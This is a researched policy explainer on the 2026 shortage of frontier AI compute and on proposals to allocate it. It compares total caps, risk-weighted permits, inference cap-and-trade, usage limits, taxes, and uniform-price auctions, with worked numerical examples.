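# Allocating access to frontier AI compute: auctions, caps and per-buyer limits

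## Why AI compute is scarce and who gets it now

AI compute is the processing power that companies use to train artificial intelligence models and run them for users. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia, and much of the rest from chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Data centres hold tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, wired together so that many can work on one task. Frontier compute means the large clusters of advanced chips that a developer needs to train the most capable models or run them for many users.

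For much of 2026, buyers wanted more compute than suppliers could deliver. Companies decided who got it through contracts, prices and usage limits, while the United States government intervened mainly to keep advanced chips from Chinese firms. Some researchers have proposed that a public body cap total compute and issue permits within that limit.

### Chips, hours and operations

A data centre owner has a stock of chips, and users consume time on them, measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is the use of one chip for one hour, so a chip can supply at most 8,760 GPU-hours a year, and unused hours can't be saved for later. A rule about compute can therefore apply to the chips or to the hours, and a firm can have a lot of one but very little of the other.

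Chips also differ in computing power, so a plain count is misleading. *AI Chip Owners*, from the research group Epoch AI, converts them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a peak rate about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because it is based on peak arithmetic speed, while a chip's usefulness depends on the job.

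A third quantity is the work done, which researchers measure in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. As of mid-2026, Epoch AI put the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. If an H100 sustains 4×10^14 useful operations a second in training, roughly 40% of its 16-bit peak, one GPU-hour yields about 1.4×10^18 FLOP. The run would then need about 350 million GPU-hours, or nearly five months on a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

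### Where supply runs short

Compute is scarce even though supply is growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, total capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year, and the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter doubles about every nine months. Demand has grown faster. OpenAI's service for business customers processed six billion tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per minute in October 2025 and 15 billion by late March 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times ran as *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. Demand grew mainly because of agents, AI tools that carry out long tasks on their own and use far more computation than a chat does.

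Chip supply cannot grow quickly because each chip has to pass through several stages of production, and in 2026 most of them were full. At the first stage, fabrication, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had committed all the output of its 3-nanometre lines through 2026, as AI Central's *Sold Out* (2026) reported in July, and Samsung's 4-nanometre lines had no room until after 2027. The next stage is packaging, which bonds a processor to its memory. Every high-end data-centre chip from Nvidia or AMD goes through a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS, which was sold out to the end of 2026, with waiting times running into 2027.

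Memory is another constraint, since each of these processors needs a stack of high-bandwidth memory beside it. The evidence for this constraint is less direct. *Alarmzeichen für NVIDIA-Aktie?* (2026), a German market report from July, described a build-out that depended increasingly on memory and other supporting hardware. It reported that shares of memory makers such as Micron and SK hynix were rising while Nvidia's lagged.

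The last constraint is electricity. The head of the cloud company Vultr told the Journal in April that customers had already claimed all the power available through 2026. A data centre needs about twice the power of its chips, by Epoch AI's estimate, because servers and cooling also use power. In early November, Sterling (2026), in *Bubble or Boom?*, described AI hardware sitting in warehouses until it could be plugged in. Such hardware counts towards the stock of chips but provides no GPU-hours. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

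The number of available compute hours is therefore nearly fixed over a few months. A higher price changes who gets them but adds very few.

### How companies allocate compute among themselves

The chipmaker Nvidia is the first to choose who gets AI chips. Its top four or five customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to company disclosures used in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Nvidia does not choose buyers on price alone. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* relayed a Financial Times report that Nvidia had verbally told its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms. An approved-buyer list had already cut the number of authorised Asian buyers by more than half. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied the 51% rule.

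Nvidia also backs some of its customers financially. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing The Information, put Nvidia's guarantees and other commitments for new data centres at up to $164.5 billion, including promises to pay the landlord if a cloud company defaults. A small cloud company with that backing can borrow more easily, so Nvidia influences which of its customers grow. Samsung's foundry has gone further and set quotas on some of its production lines, giving existing customers priority.

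Large buyers lock up capacity for years. Big cloud companies order chips up to three years ahead and sell the capacity before building it, according to the software firm Cast AI in Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse*, from October 2025. (Prices instead rose steeply over the following year.) Google owns more AI chips than any other company, yet it pays $920 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia GPUs belonging to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now includes his AI firm xAI. That is about $11.50 per GPU-hour, at 730 hours a month. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has committed up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX through 2029, according to Sen in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. After an initial period, however, the customer can leave these contracts on 90 days' notice, so the totals overstate the firm commitment.

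Everyone else rents what remains. Rental terms range from on-demand use, often called the spot market, to five years, and most deals are private. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that helps AI companies find capacity, wrote in *The Great GPU Shortage* that renting a cluster is "like trying to buy drugs". Compilers of price indexes have to piece them together from scattered quotes and surveys.

### The shortage of 2026 and the easing in November

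As compute grew scarcer in late 2025, CoreWeave, one of the largest of the newer clouds that specialise in AI chips, raised its prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one. The spot price of an hour on one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then its most advanced generation, rose 48%, from $2.75 in early February 2026 to $4.08 in April, according to the data firm Ornn's index.

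AI companies that could not get enough compute limited their users' access. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that the coding tool Windsurf introduced daily and weekly quotas in March, Anthropic tightened its session limits late that month, and GitHub announced new limits for Copilot on 10 April. Anthropic's limits applied from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, when demand peaked. OpenAI closed its video app Sora, in part to free chips for coding and business products. In May, Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 GPUs, and said it would use the capacity to lift the peak-hour limits for paying subscribers, as Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reported.

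Even large companies cannot always buy as much AI capacity as they want. Meta had been using Google's Gemini models to remove harmful content and scams. In March, Google told Meta it could not supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy, and Meta told its staff to use tokens sparingly. The Financial Times first reported this in late June, and Constantin (2026), in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*, adds that several other Google clients faced the same limits. Meta has since moved some of this work to a model of its own. Google had no public rule for deciding how much capacity to give a direct competitor.

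Spot prices swung widely in the meantime. The B200, a Blackwell chip, fell from $6.11 an hour on 30 May to $4.22 on 21 June, then climbed again. By late October its rental price was 120% above January's level, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

The shortage eased more broadly in November. The US government announced that shipments of advanced chips to four South-East Asian countries would need its permission, and that it would soon restrict data centres anywhere that give Chinese firms remote access to such chips. Asian data centres that had counted on Chinese tenants began looking for American ones. The index firm Liquid Compute priced an hour on the newer B300 at $7.72 at the end of October and $7.19 in late November, according to *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a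 Bloomberg story published in The Business Times. The November price was still 58% higher than a year earlier, when it was $4.55.

Other signs came from sellers. SpaceX cut its rate for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, and sought a new tenant for about 50,000 older chips after Anthropic declined to renew the lease. On 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". According to a Taiwanese summary, NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, one executive told the publication that rents on multi-year contracts for some advanced chips had dropped 30–40% within weeks. At a trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of attendees had come to sell and 23% to buy. A few days later, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that some start-ups were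 quietly trying to rent out capacity they had over-ordered.

The 30–40% figure comes from one unnamed person, and broader measures show a milder fall. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for the B300 and the related GB300 fell 10% in November. Ornn's B200 rate fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, but in early December it was $8.92, up from $6.38 three months earlier, according to Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. SemiAnalysis put the same chip at $6.62. The gap between the two trackers is a reason to trust the direction of these indexes more than their levels. The indexes also draw mostly on newer, smaller cloud providers and provide little information about the largest companies, which dominate demand.

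Musk offered an explanation that would reconcile some of this evidence. He said SpaceX was seeing prices fall for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs where network speed matters little, and rise significantly for large, well-connected ones. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reported the remark and noted that he gave no percentages. He also had an interest in the matter, as both a supplier of compute and a prospective renter. If he is right, the easing has hardly affected frontier compute, because training a leading model takes a large, well-connected cluster, and prices for those were still rising.

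### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and their share is growing. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of the world total, and Meta about a tenth.

The list of users looks different. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. Google and Meta own enormous fleets, but their frontier AI labs get only a part of them. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which mostly serves outside customers, and Meta needs many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see. The most recent estimates of use, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), cover five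 developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% interval | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company, some rented |
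| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Parent company |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the world's running compute if 16 million were operating and about half if only 12 million were. The rest served smaller developers, recommendation systems, openly available models and other uses. These numbers are a year old, and the market multiplies every year. The intervals are also wide enough that Google DeepMind may well have been ahead of OpenAI.

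The effect of any limit on one company's compute depends on whether it counts the chips a company owns or the chips it uses. A cap on ownership would restrict Amazon, which rents out many of its chips, but not OpenAI, perhaps the largest user.

Use of compute may also become more concentrated. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of world compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. OpenAI grew at about that pace in 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI doubts that anyone can sustain it for long, because once two firms use most of the supply, they can grow no faster than the supply does.

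### Three aims for an allocation scheme

A public scheme could try to put chips to their most valuable use. Companies already try to do this internally, as OpenAI did when it gave up video for coding. Prices do it between companies if what a buyer will pay is a fair measure of value, but often it isn't. A university laboratory, for example, may have an excellent use for a thousand GPUs but no money to pay for them.

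Another aim in allocating compute is to prevent concentrated power. In 2026 Google decided how much AI its competitor Meta could use, and SpaceX rented compute to Anthropic and Google, which both develop models that compete with its own. Someone who worries about concentrated power will accept some loss of efficiency to keep several independent developers supplied.

Others want to slow AI development or steer it, for instance by limiting total compute until safety research catches up, or by reserving some of it for medicine. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026 and that other company heads agreed.

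A hypothetical example shows how these aims conflict. Suppose there are 100,000 chips. Firm A would pay $12 per GPU-hour for up to 80,000 of them, and firm B would pay $8 for up to 60,000. If the chips go to whoever values them most, A gets 80,000 and B gets 20,000, and together they produce $1.12 million of value an hour. A limit of 50,000 per buyer splits the chips evenly and reduces the value to $1 million an hour. Over a year of continuous use, making the two competitors equal therefore costs a little more than $1 billion. If the government instead allows only 60,000 chips in order to slow AI development, and sets no limit per buyer, A outbids B for all of them and its share rises from 80% to 100%.

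## Deciding whether to cap compute, and what to count

A government that dislikes how companies share out compute can do several things besides limiting it, such as leaving the market alone, helping to build more, running its own data centres or regulating the companies that sell access. A total cap goes much further by limiting the combined amount of compute that everyone may build or use in a given period. So far, such caps have only been proposed. The nearest precedent is an export rule from January 2025, when the Biden administration limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy from the United States. The Trump administration later withdrew the rule.

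### The case against a cap

The argument for leaving the market alone is that when an hour on a chip rents for far more than it costs to supply, chipmakers add production lines, cloud companies build data centres, and the price falls. This takes years, and a cap would block the new supply. If governments let compute only double each year, the world would have 8 times as much after three years, compared with nearly 18 times if it kept growing 2.6-fold a year, as it has recently.

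A cap would also create a scarcity rent, which is the gap between what users will pay and what a service costs to supply. Suppose an hour of compute costs $3 to supply and sells for $8 under the cap. The extra $5 exists only because of the cap, and companies would lobby hard to receive it.

Séb Krier, who works at a frontier AI developer and once worked for the British government, made this objection to Plan A, the most detailed proposal for a cap. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* reprints his criticism and answers it. Krier complained of "state-administered scarcity rents" and wrote that using a cap to spread AI more widely was like calling rent control a housing policy. He also feared that the monitoring a cap requires would give governments the tools for repression. A cap fixes a quantity rather than a price, so a limit on the number of taxi licences would be a closer comparison than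 rent control. But his objection still holds, because such limits also make taxis scarce and expensive.

People who want to slow AI development accept that a cap makes compute scarce, because that is its purpose. Plan A argues that a cap would give people about ten more years to study AI systems and try out regulations before anyone builds one far beyond human ability. One co-author adds that tradable permits are the most libertarian way to do this, since the state sets the total and companies decide among themselves who uses it. The same co-author traces most of the dispute with Krier to a disagreement about AI itself. If machines much smarter than people are close, a few years of lost growth are worth accepting, but if they are not, the cap sacrifices new medicines and higher incomes for very little benefit.

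People who worry about concentrated power have a different reason to distrust the market. The five largest owners of AI compute increased their share even as the total multiplied. A cap wouldn't necessarily spread ownership either, and without a per-buyer limit it could concentrate ownership further.

### Easing the shortage without a cap

The simplest alternative is to build more computing capacity. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, urged Congress in 2026 to ensure that the country has enough electricity for AI and that developers can build data centres. More capacity would help every buyer a little, but slowly, and the companies that already order years ahead would probably get most of it.

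Public compute helps particular users, such as university researchers. Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* that companies had more than 1,000 times as much compute as universities, and that no university could build a frontier system. A government can run a shared facility for researchers or pay for their time on commercial clouds. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) discuss such subsidised access in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. At $4 a GPU-hour, 100,000 chips would cost about $3.5 billion a year. That would be a lot of compute for universities, but OpenAI would hardly notice it, because it amounts to only about 0.6% of the AI compute running at the end of 2025.

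A government could also require cloud companies to serve all customers on fair terms, as many countries require of telephone networks. Under such a rule, Google could not favour its own AI lab over Meta when capacity ran short. But fairness is hard to define during a shortage. If customers ask for 150 units and the cloud has 100, it could give each customer two-thirds of its request, but customers would then learn to ask for more than they need. The regulator would also have to decide whether Google's own lab counts as a customer, and what to do about existing contracts that commit most of the capacity for years.

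None of these measures would slow AI development, and building more would probably speed it up. Three recent proposals would limit compute instead, each for a different reason.

### A cap on chip and robot production

Plan A comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and AI far beyond human ability arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The authors put the chance of something like this happening at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours' podcast interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

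The agreement described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) begins with the supply of chips. (The blog's author wrote small parts of the plan.) The two governments order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and they send inspectors to the factories. They then use sales records to trace the chips already sold, and expect to find 98.5% of them. All the chips, old and new, go to data centres that both governments can audit.

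Under the plan, governments also cap growth in the production of compute and robots at fourfold a year and confine AI-run industry to monitored economic zones. Companies need a permit for each unit. As Buteau describes it in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments auction the permits and pay the proceeds to their citizens as a dividend. The plan covers robots because they can build chip factories, and because a country whose robot economy grew much faster than its rival's could soon threaten that rival.

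By 2032 the American cap stands at 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, according to passages quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly sympathetic review on the forum LessWrong. Five billion is 250 times all the AI compute that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 6 billion at the end of 2031 and 16 billion a year later. The cap is therefore loose by present standards. It restrains companies in the scenario only because AI-run factories could otherwise expand much faster. (80,000 Hours describes a limit of one doubling a year, which seems to refer to economic growth and not to chip production.)

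A robot permit costs about $200,000 in the scenario. If companies paid that for all 80 million robots, governments would raise $16 trillion, or about $46,000 for each of some 350 million Americans. This is close to the review's figure of $45,000 for the 2032 dividend. In Astral Codex Ten's account, the dividend starts a year later at $25,000 and rises with the production of compute, reaching $1.6 million by 2035. These sums depend on the scenario's forecast of explosive growth. Krier doubts that the economy will grow even 50% in 2032, and with ordinary growth the permits would be worth far less.

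The reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part to negotiate. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would reject a limit that froze the numbers at the time of signing. Negotiators would also have to define a robot. The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement for a year or two.

### Permits weighted by risk

Joel Christoph's proposal, published by the World Economic Forum in February 2026, applies only to the training of powerful models. A regulator would define which training runs are high-stakes, mainly by how much compute they use, and then cap the total compute for all such runs in a given period. Developers would need tradable permits to cover each run.

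The permit scheme in Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* has an unusual feature, a risk multiplier. Independent evaluators would assess a developer's safeguards, and the result would raise or lower the number of permits it needs. For a run of 5×10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest known in mid-2026, a careful developer with a multiplier of 0.8 would need permits for 4×10^26 FLOP, and a careless one with a multiplier of 1.5 would need permits for 7.5×10^26. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the rule. Money from permit auctions could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them.

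This gives developers a financial reason to invest in safety, but it also makes a lot of money depend on the evaluators' judgment. The run in the example takes about 350 million GPU-hours, so if permits cost $2 per GPU-hour, lowering the multiplier from 1.5 to 0.8 would save the developer about $490 million. Evaluators would face heavy pressure while having to express something as uncertain as the danger of a future model in a single number. The weighting also loosens the cap, because total training compute could exceed the nominal cap by a quarter if every developer earned a multiplier of 0.8.

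Christoph acknowledges several problems, including developers who split their work to stay below the threshold and governments that misuse the monitoring. He also grants that compute is not itself a harm. But he argues that an imperfect price on risk works better than none, and he believes carbon markets and bank capital rules have shown this.

### Free allowances for running models

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a limit on inference, the running of finished models for users, to reduce AI's energy use and help smaller companies compete. Training would be exempt because Bornstein and Bedi think limiting it would damage research. Each year, companies above a certain size would receive allowances that they could use, sell or save. The allowances would be free because Bornstein and Bedi fear that companies would move abroad if they had to pay.

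Each company's allowance A follows from a formula:

A = O × B × C

O is the company's output, measured as the FLOP it uses for inference. B is a benchmark for the energy an efficient company needs per FLOP. C is an adjustment, normally 1, which the regulator can raise to reward clean power or lower to punish past violations or monopolistic conduct. A company that uses E energy per FLOP can perform A/E FLOP with its allowance, A.

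Suppose two companies each have an output of 100, and B and C both equal 1, so each receives 100 allowances. The company with an E of 0.8 could perform 125 units of FLOP, so it can serve its users and sell its surplus allowances. The company with an E of 1.25 could perform only 80, so it must buy allowances or cut back.

Bornstein and Bedi then prove that a company in such a system uses less compute. In their model, a company that uses x FLOP has a loss from AI errors that shrinks as 1/x^k, and each FLOP costs a. The company adds FLOP until the gain from one more, k/x^(k+1), equals its cost, so it uses x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). With tradable allowances, using a FLOP also means giving up the chance to sell its allowance at a price b. The cost per FLOP rises to a + b, and the company's best choice falls to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, for example, use drops from 10 units to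 about 7.1. The result holds even for a company with spare allowances.

The proof takes the allowance price as given, covers a single year and ignores saved allowances. If the regulator issues more allowances than companies want, the price falls to zero and the effect disappears. The formula makes such a surplus likely because it ties each company's allowance to its own output. A one-year model also can't capture companies' incentive to use more compute if doing so brings them more free allowances the next year, as it could with the rolling averages that Bornstein and Bedi mention.

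The formula also doesn't limit total compute. If every company becomes 10% more efficient and the regulator lowers the benchmark by 10%, the companies can all perform as many FLOP as before with 10% less energy. Bornstein and Bedi expect a falling benchmark to reduce FLOP too, but this doesn't follow from their formula. The scheme could cut the energy used per FLOP, which is one of their aims, but it would do little to slow AI development.

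### What to count

Regulators who want to limit AI usually focus on compute because, as Sastry and colleagues argue, they can detect it, deny it to people and measure it. Algorithms and data are much easier to copy and hide. But the three proposals measure compute differently. Plan A counts chips at the factory, Christoph counts the computation in large training runs, and Bornstein and Bedi issue allowances for power.

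| Unit | What it measures well | How companies could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | Growth in supply, at a handful of factories | Stock up before the cap begins; sell AI chips as consumer chips; put more computing power into each chip |
| Chips installed | The capacity a holder could use at once | Keep chips in warehouses during the count; fail to report small sites |
| GPU-hours | Actual use, which clouds already meter for billing | Move work to faster chips; record research as customer service |
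| FLOP per training run | The scale of one model's training | Split a run into parts; train on a larger model's answers; do more of the computation after training |
| Electricity | Activity at large sites, which are hard to hide | Buy more efficient chips; generate power on site |

The choice of unit can determine whether a cap works. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can supply 876 million GPU-hours and perform about 1.2×10^27 FLOP in a year, and it draws about 140 megawatts including servers and cooling. If its owner replaces every H100 with a Google TPUv7, peak computing power rises about 2.3-fold. A cap on the number of chips or GPU-hours would not count this increase, and a cap on electricity would reflect it only to the extent that the new chips draw more power. A cap in H100-equivalents would count it, but someone would have to keep the conversion rates up to date, and chip designers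 would try to score low on whatever test the regulator used.

AI chips are easiest to count at the factory because so few companies make them, but a factory count leaves out existing stocks, includes chips that nobody has installed yet and gives little information about who can use what. The regulator must also decide which chips count. Plan A at first exempts consumer hardware such as gaming cards. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that if production of this hardware seemed likely to reach about twice the current level, governments might extend the permits to it or have manufacturers redesign the chips so they cannot train AI.

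FLOP per training run comes closest to what Christoph wants to control, but it covers a shrinking part of the problem as developers use more computation after training. It is also the easiest unit to game, because developers decide where one run ends and another begins. For a total cap, H100-equivalents installed in data centres seem the best basis, with electricity bills as a check. A per-buyer limit also needs to count GPU-hours, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute.

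None of the units in the table adjusts for better software. Bornstein and Bedi point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which matched leading models at a fraction of the cost after American export controls restricted its access to chips, and they think the shortage encouraged this efficiency. If developers halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a fixed cap would after four years allow as much as a cap 16 times higher would have allowed at the start. To limit what AI can do, a government would have to keep lowering its cap, and each reduction would give developers another reason to use compute more efficiently.

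### Fixing the quantity or the price

A government can also tax compute and let companies decide how much to use at the higher price. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) explains when each approach is better. A tax and a cap could produce the same result if a regulator knew exactly what compute was worth to companies, but in practice it has to guess. If it guesses wrong under a tax, companies will use more or less compute than it intended. Under a cap, the price will be higher or lower than it expected, so the better choice depends on which of these errors does more damage.

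Suppose a regulator expects companies to use 10 million chips if they pay an extra $5 per GPU-hour, and expects each further dollar to reduce use by a million chips. It can charge a $5 tax or issue permits for 10 million chips. Then suppose companies are willing to pay $4 more per GPU-hour than it expected for any number of chips. Use rises to 14 million chips under the tax, while under the cap it stays at 10 million and the permit price rises to $9 per GPU-hour.

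If every chip does $5 of harm an hour however many there are, the tax gives exactly the right result, while the cap keeps out 4 million chips that would have been worth using, a loss of $8 million an hour. If the harm from each additional chip instead rises by $4 for every million beyond the first 10 million, the best total is 10.8 million chips. The cap is then slightly too strict and loses $1.6 million an hour, while the tax allows far too many chips and loses $25.6 million an hour.

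If the value and harm of another unit of compute both change linearly with use, Weitzman's formula gives the expected advantage of a tax over a cap as σ²(c − d)/(2c²). Here c is how fast that value falls as use grows, d is how fast that harm rises, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the value. A tax is better when c is larger than d, and a cap is better when d is larger.

A tax suits pollution from data centres, since each additional data centre does about as much damage as the one before. For the dangers Plan A warns about, a cap makes more sense if risk climbs steeply beyond some level of compute. Nobody has measured how steeply risk climbs or shown that it depends on total compute, so the choice of a cap rests largely on judgment.

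Taxes have practical limits too. The supply of compute hardly changes over a few months, so a new tax would mostly reduce suppliers' profits and leave use about the same. A tax designed for another purpose may also be too small to matter. Bornstein and Bedi cite a proposal to charge data centres $0.052 per kilowatt-hour to curb emissions. A B300 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, or roughly twice that with its share of servers and cooling, so the tax would add about 15 cents to the hourly rental price, which was $7.19 in late November 2026.

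A government that mainly wants to share the proceeds of AI can tax compute and pay citizens a dividend without capping how much anyone builds. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, survey compute and robot permits alongside taxes on capital, compute and tokens. They conclude that if AI could do all essential work, shared ownership of capital, or a basic income funded by taxing capital, would be most likely to produce a lasting reduction in inequality.

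### Limiting uses instead of buyers

A rule can also restrict what companies do with their compute. Kokotajlo's group suggests that the United States require AI developers to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and at most 20% for research and development. This is meant to slow the automation of AI research without restricting the public's access. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo called the idea somewhat ambitious but thought the government could start on it immediately, without waiting for a deal with China.

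An 80/20 rule, which would leave 20% of compute for research, would be a drastic change. Paying customers accounted for at most 27–38% of Anthropic's compute spending, according to figures from the company's 2026 accounts in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025, so the rule would have left it 238,000 for research. If chips divide in the same way as spending, the accounts suggest that roughly 740,000 to 870,000 were used for something other than serving paying customers. Some of those probably served free users, so the rule's effect would depend heavily on who counts as a customer.

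Another reason the line between AI research and other uses of compute is hard to police is that automated research consists largely of running models. Cloud companies can often tell whether a job trains a model or runs one, but a thousand AI agents designing experiments for Anthropic may look much the same from the outside as a thousand agents writing software for a bank.

IFP suggests a more conditional approach in its response to a July 2026 letter, in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to prepare to slow automated AI research if necessary. Under IFP's proposal, the government would first identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. It would encourage a company to move compute to customers, new applications or safety work only if the company crossed a threshold. This avoids imposing an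 unnecessary limit, but it depends on regulators recognising that a company has crossed a threshold before the company has gone far beyond it.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks the narrower question of who should give up compute if a developer should do more safety research. His model initially gives 50% of compute to capability research, which makes AI more powerful, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. At full speed, AI reaches the level of the best human experts in 18 months. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the risk of disaster from then on.

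Taking compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but it also delays better models and the point at which capability research ends and frees its chips. Taking compute from customers reduces their service somewhat now but causes no delay. Halving capability research's share of compute extends the 18-month research period by only 4.1 months, because in the model, progress depends on the square root of research compute and total compute doubles every six months.

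The answer depends on what happens to those chips afterwards. If customers will eventually get more than 63.5% of all compute, finishing is valuable to them, and they lose less for each reduction in risk if the safety compute comes from their share than if it comes from capability research. If they will get less than that, capability research should contribute as well. In Gan's baseline, customers can use all the released chips, which would raise their share to 95%, so the safety compute comes from customers. But he finds the opposite when research takes more than about 64% of compute at the start, and according to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of compute goes to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, customers would lose less for each reduction in risk if the safety compute came from capability research.

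If lost service is limited to about two months' worth, moving compute from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. Allowing cuts to capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point, so at this limit the timing of safety work matters more than where the compute comes from.

Gan takes the 75% from the AI Futures Project, so his results depend on its judgment and do not confirm it. He also assumes a single developer with no interests of its own, a regulator that can see and control every use of compute, and a danger that ends once AI reaches expert level. The model is still useful for judging an 80/20 rule. If the 20% has to cover both safety and capability research, every additional hour of safety work must come from capability research. In Gan's baseline, that sacrifices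 more than taking the hour from the other 80%.

### Who decides which uses to allow

Any limit on how compute is used needs someone to settle doubtful cases. Critics have pointed out that Plan A explains in detail how governments would monitor each other's data centres, and how they could destroy the newer ones if the agreement collapsed, but gives no procedure for deciding what companies may do with their compute while the agreement is in force. The critics argue that without something like the dispute panels in trade agreements, neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to make its economy so vulnerable to the other.

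In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo said that each country would regulate its own companies. Because AI research would be public, other countries could see what each country allowed and object. He expects them to yell, bargain and threaten at first, and hopes that a more formal process run by experts will develop. He does not propose a global regulator, which he considers less realistic. In their reply to Krier, its authors wrote that they wished they had more specific proposals for many parts of the plan, and invited suggestions.

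Bargaining of this kind might stop one alarming experiment, but it is a poor basis for selling trillions of dollars' worth of permits. A company will bid less for the right to run a million chips if a dispute between governments could rule out its main use for them the following year, and lower bids would shrink the citizens' dividend.

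## Handing out the capped amount: auctions, free allocation and merit review

A government that caps compute has to decide who gets permits to use it. It can auction them, give them to companies in proportion to past use, hold a lottery, or ask experts to judge applications. A public data centre faces the same choice when researchers want more GPU-hours than it has. The method determines whether the scarcity rent goes to the public or to whoever receives the permits.

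### An auction with four bidders

Suppose a regulator is selling 100 units of compute and won't accept less than 3 per unit, its reserve price. Lab A wants 60 units and values them at 10 each. B wants 40 at 8, C wants 20 at 7, and D wants 10 at 5. The regulator fills the highest bids first and charges every winner the same price, equal to the highest losing bid. A and B take all 100 units and pay 7 per unit, which is C's bid.

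This is a uniform-price auction. If the labs bid what the units are worth to them, the compute goes to the labs that value it most, and the regulator doesn't need to know anything about their plans. Lab A pays 7 for each of 60 units that are worth 10 to it, so it gains 180.

But A can gain more by asking for less, which economists call demand reduction. If it asks for only 30 units, the four labs together want exactly 100, every bid succeeds, and the price falls to the reserve of 3. A gives up 30 units that would have earned it 3 each, but it saves 4 on each of the 30 it still buys, so its gain rises to 210.

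| | A asks for 60 (price 7) | A asks for 30 (price 3) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 units, gain 180 | 30 units, gain 210 |
| B | 40 units, gain 40 | 40 units, gain 200 |
| C | Nothing | 20 units, gain 80 |
| D | Nothing | 10 units, gain 20 |
| Regulator's revenue | 700 | 300 |
| Total value of the compute to its users | 920 | 810 |

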